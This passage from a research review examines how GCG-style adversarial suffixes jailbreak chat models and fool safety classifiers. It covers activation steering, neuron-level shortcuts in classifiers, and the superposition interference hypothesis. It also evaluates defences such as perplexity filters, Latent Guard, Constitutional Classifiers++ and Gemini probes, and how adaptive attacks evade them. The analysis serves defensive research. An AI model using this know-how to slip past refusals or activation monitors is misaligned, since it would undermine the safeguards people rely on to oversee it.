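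The researchers tested the dangerous directions by steering against them during attacks, and used random directions as a control. The scores are averages on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful:

| Model | Attack alone | Steering along random directions | Steering against the dangerous directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

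In Qwen, random directions produced a third of the effect, which is more evidence that suffixes are fragile. The dangerous directions worked much better in both models, so the direction of the change in activation matters. The models also kept answering harmless requests, refusing at most 0.6% of them on safety grounds.

This still doesn't validate the individual labels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every concept's direction, including the general direction for good and bad. Steering against ciphered-request fulfilment would also move the activation along every direction that overlaps with it. A stricter control would use concepts that are unrelated to safety but overlap just as much with the general direction. Researchers could also remove the shared directions from a suffix's shift and see which labels still rank near the top. If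 ciphered-request fulfilment still ranked there, that label would be much more convincing.

### Neurons in classifiers that read in both directions

The best evidence about individual neurons comes from classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful instead of replying to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) studies four such classifiers from the BERT family. A GCG suffix built for one of them makes it label a harmful text as safe.

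A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output. If neuron $n$ responds to the direction $w_n$ and writes the vector $o_n$, the MLP adds

$$\sum_n g(w_n \cdot x)\, o_n$$

to the residual stream, where $g$ is a fixed function such as ReLU, and I leave out constant terms. Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error.

The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching to trace the suffixes' effect, and found the same two stages in all four classifiers. Neurons in the early MLPs respond at the suffix tokens, and attention then spreads the signal to the rest of the text. Suffixes from independent searches relied on the same small set of neurons. This is better evidence of convergence than overlapping SAE features, because patching measures the effect on the verdict, not just activity.

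The second stage depends on attention keys. To decide how much attention position $i$ gives to position $j$, a head computes a query $q_i$ from the activation at $i$ and a key $k_j$ from the activation at $j$. Apart from a constant factor, the score is their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

Suppose the text is "forge a passport" followed by one suffix token, the query at "passport" is $(1, 1)$, and all four scores are 0. Each token then gets a quarter of the attention. If early neurons change the suffix token's key from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, its score rises to 3 and its share of the attention to 87%. Although nothing about the word "passport" has changed, the head now writes mostly suffix content at that position, so the next layer receives a different activation for "passport".

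The causal mask prevents this in a chat model, but in a BERT-style model every token can attend to every other. These classifiers also usually compute their output from a special token at the start of the text, a position that no suffix could affect in a chat model.

A chat model could still have the first stage, which doesn't depend on the direction of reading. The keys of the suffix tokens could then draw the template tokens' attention away from the request. This would fit the finding in *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* that suffix tokens tend to receive unusually high attention from later tokens. To look for neurons involved in this effect, researchers could patch early MLP activations at the suffix tokens between successful and failed suffixes and check whether the template tokens' attention changes.

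The classifier study also tested its descriptions of the neurons by basing readable texts on them. These texts fooled the classifiers and some much larger safety monitors. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with harmless text in the training data but don't make a text harmless. For example, a monitor trained on many safe recipes might treat cooking words as a sign of safety.

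Predicting mistakes on new text is a demanding test of a neuron's description, because a wrong description would be a poor guide to writing text that misleads the model. A steering vector, by contrast, can work even if its label is wrong. A control using descriptions of neurons the suffixes don't rely on would make the result stronger, since some readable additions might fool a weak classifier whatever neurons they target.

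## Does an unreadable suffix mean something to the model?

Refusal directions, attention weights and SAE features describe what changes once a model has read a suffix. They don't explain why a string of word fragments should have such an effect in the first place. There are three main explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Why the suffix works | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
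| hidden instruction | the string encodes a command, such as "begin by agreeing", in a form people can't read | some readable text has the same effect, and changing part of the string changes the matching part of the effect |
| non-robust features | the string contains patterns that go with compliant answers in the training data, though people don't notice them | models trained on similar data respond alike, and a new model can learn something useful from such strings |
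| interference | the tokens activate unrelated features that happen to overlap with the features behind refusal | the active features have no common theme, and models whose features overlap less are harder to attack |

These hypotheses can be true together. A model may learn a pattern from its training data and store it in dimensions that it also uses for other patterns.

If a suffix encoded a general command to ignore the rules, it should work on most requests. Arditi and colleagues made 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B, each for one request, and singled out just one that worked well on a wide range of other requests. If most suffixes encode instructions, those instructions must be much more specific than a command to ignore the rules.

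### Unreadable strings for harmless tasks

Harmless tasks are better for finding hidden meaning because refusal doesn't interfere. Several groups have used GCG or a variant to find unreadable strings that serve as a whole prompt or as background text for a question.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that do the same job as an ordinary prompt $p^*$. They sampled 100 replies to $p^*$ from Vicuna-7B and searched for a string $p$ that made those replies as probable as possible. This minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

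$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{replies to } p^*}\big[\log P(\text{reply} \mid p^*) - \log P(\text{reply} \mid p)\big],$$

which is zero if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a jumble that still contained the words "of stars" and had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same replies, guessed that the prompt had been "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The jumble was therefore closer in effect to the original prompt than a sensible paraphrase was. The comparison is biased towards the jumble, though, because only the search minimised divergence directly.

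The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's readable guess, and Melamed and colleagues tested strings found this way on other models. On every model but one, more than half of the strings got the top rating. Some of that success may come from readable words left over from GPT-4's guess.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched instead for strings that make a model produce one exact sentence. They took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news titles, company emails and a collection of toxic statements. In Vicuna-7B, they found a working string for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the email sentences. For random sequences of tokens, the success rate was below 3%. The search can therefore draw out text that is already fairly probable under the model, but it can't make the model produce just any text.

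Some tokens in the strings were related to their targets. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, although strings with more of these tokens were no more successful. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", a word that never appeared in the targets. A model trained on many web pages would have learned what kind of text usually follows that word, so the token may work by association rather than as part of a command.

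Cherepanova and Zou also compared the strings with the readable instruction "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. In Llama-2, successful strings made the target more probable than the readable instruction did, while in Vicuna the instruction generally did better. A two-dimensional map of Llama-2's final activations showed the strings in a separate cluster from both readable instructions and random tokens. The separation from random tokens is unsurprising, since the model was about to produce different text. But the strings and the readable instructions were meant to produce the same sentences, so their separation is slight evidence against the idea that the model converts the string into the readable instruction, though such maps can exaggerate gaps between clusters.

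### What a model can translate back

The most direct evidence that unreadable text can mean something to a model comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a readable text and inserted special characters, then searched for token changes that made two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to translate the string back into the original. The models recovered the exact original for 56% of short invented facts and 66% of simple maths problems.

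The search optimised for translation, so these figures mostly show that it worked. A better test is whether the strings are useful for something else. Duan and colleagues used them as background for readable questions, and gave both to five models that had played no part in the search:

| Background text | Questions about invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| readable original | 98% | 88% |
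| shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| string after the search | 80% | 54% |

The final string gave far more correct answers than the shuffled version, even in models not used in the search. The shuffled version is the important control because it contains the original words, so a model that only picked out keywords should do equally well with both. The search must therefore have added information about how the words fit together, or at least made the existing words easier to use.

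Even so, the strings kept words from the original, so they were not a separate language. Duan and colleagues report that the search did much worse when they excluded those words. One of their maths examples still contains "starfish", "arms", "7" and "5".

They also argue that models work out the right order of the keywords while reading the question, because the activations for the garbled and readable versions become more similar at that point. This evidence is weak because the causal mask means the change can only appear at the question's tokens. Those tokens are the same in both versions, so we would expect some convergence even if the garbled text meant nothing.

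### What happens when tokens are missing or out of order

If an unreadable string works like a sentence, its parts should have separate functions. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested this with ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, continue with an exact sentence. They deleted tokens one at a time and found that about 20% could be removed without changing the continuation. The search that produces these strings has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some tokens may only be padding.

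The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes tended to be related in meaning to the original, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes but still couldn't be deleted without changing the continuation. The last token could almost never be deleted or replaced, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation.

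A few replacements changed the continuation sensibly. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Such changes fit the hidden-instruction hypothesis, but they were rare. Only about 3% of the relevant replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, which is a modest tendency given the natural benchmark of 50%.

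The other studies give a mixed picture:

| Study | Deleting or replacing tokens | Shuffling tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | one replacement usually changes the replies more than in a readable prompt | the effect depends on the model family |
| Cherepanova and Zou | one deletion or replacement breaks over 70% of the strings | moving four tokens breaks over 95% |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | some tokens are useless, others essential | the original continuation is almost always lost |

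In Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, the unreadable strings Melamed and colleagues found were less sensitive to word order than the readable prompts, but in Mistral they were more sensitive. Sensitivity to word order therefore depends as much on the model as on whether the text is readable.

Fragility alone is not evidence that a string lacks meaning. Cherepanova and Zou counted a string as broken if the model no longer produced the exact sentence. By that standard, a readable instruction to repeat a sentence would also break if it lost one word of the sentence. Ordinary text is also redundant. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia text without changing the continuation. After those deletions, shuffling the remaining tokens was as destructive as shuffling the unreadable strings. The unreadable strings may be fragile mainly because they are short and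 have few redundant tokens.

The last token may not be as important in a suffix. Pythia predicted its next word from the last token's position, but in a chat model the template tokens come between the suffix and the reply.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Unreadable strings could also work without encoding any message. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar explanation for images. It argues that image datasets contain brittle patterns that are highly predictive of the right label but that people can't make sense of. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't penalize it for using these non-robust features.

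Suppose that a label $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a feature $f(x)$ measures some pattern in the image $x$. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and it is also robust if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. A faint texture, for example, might predict "cat" very well until someone alters a few pixels, whereas the shape of a cat's head might remain a good predictor.

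*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tests the idea with an experiment that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes. Each photo in a dataset is altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a randomly chosen label, and the photo is stored with that label. A photo of a dog might be stored as "cat", for example. Because the labels are chosen at random, the visible animal is no guide to them. A new classifier trained on these photos still does well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing about real cats from them.

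Later papers dispute how many adversarial examples non-robust features can explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use these features and are instead blind spots of one set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. The token "wiki" could be a textual counterpart, since it is a small but predictive part of something people recognise.

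The image definition allows only changes too small for a person to notice, so it doesn't directly apply to suffixes, which are plain to see. A definition for suffixes would have to allow only added text that a reader wouldn't expect to change the right answer.

An experiment by Duan and colleagues is fairly similar to the one with mislabelled photos. They trained three base models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred these models about half the time over ones trained on readable instructions, so the garbling did little harm. Models trained on random tokens in place of the instructions did worse. However, the garbled instructions still contained words from the originals, so the models may have learned from those. The photo experiment avoids this problem by making the visible content useless for predicting the label.

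### Suffixes that impose a style

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) propose that a suffix can represent a feature of ordinary text strong enough to override refusal. To test this, they optimised suffixes on harmless requests whose answers were all poems, or all in a point-by-point format. They then added these suffixes to new harmless and harmful requests.

In Llama-2-7B, the two suffixes made of tokens each imposed their style on about 87% of answers to harmless requests. But the point-by-point suffix led to harmful answers for 67.8% of harmful requests, and the poem suffix for none. Imposing a style is therefore not enough to stop refusal in this model. The point-by-point format may matter because, unlike a poem, it is typical of helpful instructions. In Mistral-7B, which was less strictly trained, both suffixes often led to harmful answers.

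Zhao, Li and colleagues also optimised suffixes on harmful answers. Some of these suffixes gave the answers to harmless requests a recognisable style too. One made of tokens produced bullet points in 78% of answers, probably because many of the harmful answers used for the search were step-by-step instructions and the suffix picked up their format along with their content. GCG's target is much shorter, so its suffixes may carry less style or none.

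Many of the strongest results come from suffixes that are sequences of vectors rather than text, fed directly into the model. These vectors can take values that no token has, so the results show what the model can respond to, but a string of tokens may not be able to produce the same effect.

This work was inspired by the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't test it either. Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied features people can recognise, such as poems and bullet points, and that others may exist which produce no visible style. They also found suffixes with no style they could identify, and non-robust features would be most useful for explaining those.

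When an unreadable suffix does have a style, researchers could test whether the style explains its effect by replacing the suffix with a readable instruction, such as "answer in bullet points", on the same requests. If the instruction worked as well as the suffix, the style would be enough to explain the effect. If the model still refused, the suffix would have to be doing something more.

### Three features in two dimensions

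The interference hypothesis starts from the observation that a model seems to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that three features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

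$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

The dot product of any two different feature directions is −0.5. If only $f_1$ is active, with strength 1, a later layer that takes dot products gets 1 for $f_1$ and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the later layer recovers the strength of every feature exactly.

Now let $f_1$ stand for refusal, $f_2$ for cooking and $f_3$ for football, and suppose that the model refuses if the reading for $f_1$ is above 0.5. A harmful request activates $f_1$ with strength 1. If a suffix adds cooking with strength 0.6, the reading for refusal falls to 0.7, and the model still refuses. If it adds football with strength 0.6 as well, the activation becomes

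$$f_1 + 0.6 f_2 + 0.6 f_3 = (0.4,\, 0),$$

and the reading falls to 0.4. The model complies, although neither cooking nor football has anything to do with refusal. In a chat model, this sum could form at a template token.

With more dimensions, each overlap can be much smaller. If feature $i$ has strength $\delta_i$ and its dot product with the refusal feature is $\epsilon_i$, the reading changes by

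$$\sum_i \delta_i\, \epsilon_i.$$

If a hundred features each have a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of −0.05 with the refusal feature, each contributes only −0.01, but together they contribute −1, enough to cancel a refusal feature of strength 1. Ordinary text rarely activates a hundred features whose overlaps all have the same sign, but a gradient-guided search could find such a combination.

### Tests of the interference hypothesis

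*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into few dimensions, and found that vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper is cautious about extending this result to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them. They varied how often features were active in the training data, since rare features encourage superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

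In the reverse test, training the toy networks to withstand attacks reduced superposition. On average, features overlapped about twice as much in a network without this training as in one with it. Changing either superposition or robustness changed the other, so the link between them in these networks is more than a correlation.

The evidence from a real network is less direct. Nobody can count the true features of a full-sized model, so Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. The SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately when the classifier was more robust. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an explanation other than less superposition, but robust training might also make activations vary in simpler ways that are easier to reconstruct. They couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 directly,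 and they didn't test a language model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also relies on toy models and public datasets.

The evidence on suffixes is mixed. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions broke many suffixes, possibly because their effect is spread over many weak features. But the study of safety classifiers traced the effect of suffixes to a small set of neurons, which fits better with a few learned patterns. Saiyed and colleagues found that suffixes share more features within a model family than across families. Either hypothesis could explain this, because related models may have similar training data and internal geometry.

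### A systematic response is not a translation

A suffix could change a model's replies predictably without standing for any sentence. Success on many requests, shared SAE features and named concept shifts are all signs that the model responds systematically to a suffix, but they don't show that the suffix can be translated. Even the name given to a concept shift describes the change in the model, not the content of the string.

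A suffix $s$ has a translation $t$ only if the readable text $t$ can replace it. Using the measure of Melamed and colleagues, for a new request $r$ the divergence between

$$P(\text{reply} \mid r, s) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{reply} \mid r, t)$$

should be about as small as the divergence between two paraphrases of one instruction. Researchers should choose $t$ using one set of requests and test it on another, since with enough candidates some text will fit any fixed set. They should also include harmless requests. A readable translation might trigger a refusal on harmful ones simply because safety training covers readable text better, which is roughly how Cherepanova and Zou explain the success of their strings with toxic sentences.

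Editing the suffix would make the test stricter. If one part of the suffix means "use a list" and another means "begin by agreeing", removing the first part should remove the lists and leave the agreement. Replacing Phoenix with Toronto is a small example of such an effect, but in a harmless prompt. If a suffix keeps working on new requests while every candidate translation fails and edits have no predictable effect, the model's response to the suffix is systematic, but the suffix has no translation.

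*FlipJev* (2026) uses a simpler test to separate the explanations for a model that makes decisions about documents. The researchers added an instruction about the document's boundary and the suffixes kept working, which is hard to explain if the model was obeying them as commands. Chat models need the replacement test as well, because the studies that recovered readable meaning from unreadable strings had searched for strings with a known meaning or output. A GCG search for a jailbreak has no such requirement, so it may find strings that mean something, strings that work without meaning anything, or a mixture of both.

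## Can a monitor that reads activations recognise a suffix?

A suffix's effect on the activations may be consistent enough for a detector to recognise, even if nobody can translate the suffix. Building such a detector would be a demanding test of the findings so far, because it has to work on new requests and new suffixes to be useful. Some defences reduce the suffix's share of attention or shift SAE features back, but a detector only flags the prompt and doesn't change the model's computation. It can flag a prompt for the wrong reason, though, because most GCG strings are easy to spot without any information about refusal or harm.

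### A filter that needs no interpretability

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a request has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 10. Adding a suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, gives the whole prompt a probability of $10^{-10} \times 10^{-80} = 10^{-90}$, which over 30 tokens is a perplexity of 1,000. A filter that rejects prompts with a perplexity above 100 would accept the request alone but reject it with the suffix.

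The same suffix can be harder to detect in a long prompt. When it follows 580 ordinary tokens instead of ten, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 13. Checking the prompt in short windows solves this, because a window of ten suffix tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both versions of the perplexity filter on five chat models in 2023. Each threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so plain harmful requests in that set always passed. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got past the first version, and none got past the windowed version. The filters also flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions, respectively, which is far too many for a system that blocks whatever it flags.

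Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, not what it means. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, but misspelling it as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable text and poorly against readable attacks. Code, web addresses and maths can also cause false alarms, according to the same paper.

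A probe that catches 99% of GCG prompts has only matched a much simpler filter. To show that reading activations improves detection, researchers have to compare the probe and the filter at the same false-alarm rate and include fluent attacks, which the filter tends to miss.

### Three targets that look alike in training

A detector trained to separate GCG attacks from ordinary prompts could learn to respond to strange text, harmful requests or suppressed refusal. Suppressed refusal here means a weak refusal signal despite a harmful request. The definition includes the harmful request because harmless requests also have a weak refusal signal. The table shows which prompts an ideal detector of each kind would flag.

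| Prompt | Strange text | Harmful request | Suppressed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless request | no | no | no |
| harmless request with a random string | yes | no | no |
| harmful request that the model refuses | no | yes | no |
| harmful request with a suffix that fails | yes | yes | no |
| harmful request with a suffix that works | yes | yes | yes |
| harmful request in a fluent attack that works | no | yes | yes |

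If the training data contain only the first and fifth kinds of prompt, all three detectors score perfectly. Only the third detector's success would be evidence that the change described in refusal-direction research can be read on new inputs. A detector of harmful requests may be more useful for safety, though, because it doesn't depend on how the attack works.

### Latent Guard

Latent Guard, the detector from Zhao and colleagues' study of harmfulness, flags a prompt if its activation at the last instruction token is closer, on average across layers, to those of harmful examples than to those of harmless ones. It uses just 100 examples of each. It needs no second model because the chat model already computes the activations.

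Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a successor to the Llama Guard 2 classifier. The figures below are the percentages of requests that each classified correctly. The harmless requests are ones the chat model had wrongly refused.

| Chat model | Suffix attacks, Llama Guard 3 | Suffix attacks, Latent Guard | Refused harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 | Refused harmless requests, Latent Guard |
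|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 91.0% | 50.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 | 97.8% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 91.6% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every suffix attack without access to the chat model's activations. This isn't surprising, because the request is still in plain words and the search didn't optimise the suffix against Llama Guard. The suffix results therefore give no reason to prefer activations to text. There is a reason to prefer them for persuasive rewording, where Llama Guard caught between 0% and 18% of attacks, depending on the chat model, and Latent Guard caught between 42% and 75%. With handwritten templates, Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but much worse on Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% of attacks and Llama Guard caught 91.4%.

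Latent Guard also raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard on the refused harmless requests, but it raised more on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe prompts there, while Latent Guard flagged 16.5% with Llama 3, 19.9% with Qwen2 and 64.7% with Llama 2.

The Llama 2 version flagged 72.7% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, nearly the same rate as for safe prompts. This makes its perfect result on suffixes less impressive, because it adds to the earlier concern that a suffix might push the score above zero whatever the request.

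On another unfamiliar dataset, from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few harmful examples from the same dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%. The test contained no harmless texts, so part of the gain may have come from flagging more texts regardless of whether they were harmful. The gain does fit the earlier finding that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm.

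### A probe that watches the whole exchange

AI companies have since built probes into larger safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses the activations in all layers to score every token in the prompt, and every token in the reply as the model writes it.

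Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score partway through. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring those openings as harmless. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens, which stops a single spike from causing an alarm, and weight the loss at position $t$ by

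$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and they set $\tau$ to 1. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, the second would receive 99.3% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

The probe itself also needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

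When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous system.

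A 5.5% rate would flag 55,000 of a million prompts, not far below the 63,000 that the simpler perplexity filter would flag at its average rate on ordinary instructions. Either rate may be acceptable for a first stage, because a flagged prompt only goes to a better classifier. After the second stage, about 500 of the million remain flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a text classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that the text classifier misses, but these results don't show what it is.

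People attacked the full system for an estimated 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack worked on all eight. The rate was 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous system. Because the lower rate is based on a single success, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, so the difference could be due to chance.

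The main results give no figure for optimised suffixes. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret, because the system also monitors the reply and could stop a suffix attack by detecting the harmful answer without recognising the suffix.

### Probes on Gemini prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) included suffixes in their tests for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the prompt's activations at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind drew on these results when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

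The researchers built one test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks to harmful prompts. One of these jailbreaks appends a suffix, as GCG does, but the results combine all of them. For another set, a language model rewrote harmful prompts as stories. The first four columns below show the share of attacks that each detector missed, and the last shows false alarms on short, harmless coding prompts.

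| Detector | Plain attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories | Attacks in very long prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 1.05% |
| attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 87.9% | 0.3% |
| rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

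An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. The rolling version takes this average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

The causal mask helps explain why the method of combining tokens matters so much. A suffix cannot change a probe's score at any request token, but it adds tokens of its own. Suppose a request has ten tokens that each score 2, and a suffix has 20 that each score −2. The average falls from 2 to −0.67, while the maximum is still 2. In general,

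$$\max_{j \,\in\, \text{prompt with suffix}} z_j \;\ge\; \max_{j \,\in\, \text{request}} z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the score at token $j$. If a request token alone is enough to cause an alarm, no appended string can prevent it. The same is true of a maximum over short windows, provided that one of the windows inside the request crosses the threshold. A suffix can still lower scores at the template tokens, so a probe that relies on those has no such protection.

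This fits the difference between the first and third detectors, although the jailbreak set isn't limited to suffixes. It doesn't explain why the rolling probe missed fewer jailbreaks than plain attacks, even though the researchers made the jailbreaks from the same harmful prompts. The probe may have missed fewer because more tokens give it more chances of a high score, or because it responds to the jailbreak text itself. The benign test sets don't contain harmless prompts with the same jailbreaks applied, so a detector that only recognised strange text could still look very good in the second column.

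The rewritten stories are a harder test because they contain neither gibberish nor a plainly worded request. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the probe's low miss rate on known jailbreaks doesn't extend to these fluent attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also combined all the errors into a single score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that a variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but its error in their results table is 2.50%, higher than that of either Gemini model. The stronger argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Using the probe and passing about 8% of prompts on to Flash gave a lower error than either detector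 alone, though the error bars were wide.

### When the signal disappears but the attack still works

Attackers can adapt their inputs to a monitor as well as to a chat model, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. A signal can therefore predict attacks accurately without being necessary for them, as when an attack still works after the signal has gone.

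This doesn't always mean that the attack works in a new way. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request if the first number in an activation is above 2, and a probe for suppressed refusal raises an alarm if the sum of the first two numbers is below 3.

| Prompt | Activation | Model refuses | Sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful request alone | (4, 0) | yes | 4 | no |
| with a known suffix | (1, 0) | no | 1 | yes |
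| with an input that evades the probe | (1, 3) | no | 4 | no |

Both attacks lower the first number from 4 to 1, so they defeat refusal in the same way. The probe would have had perfect accuracy on the known suffixes, but only because the second number had stayed the same. A researcher might have concluded from this accuracy that the sum controls refusal.

When an attack evades the probe, researchers can test whether the probe missed a known mechanism or the attack uses a new one. They can restore the refusal component to its level in the request without the suffix. If the model then refused, the attack would still depend on suppressing refusal. If the model still complied, the attack would probably be using a mechanism that the original explanation left out.
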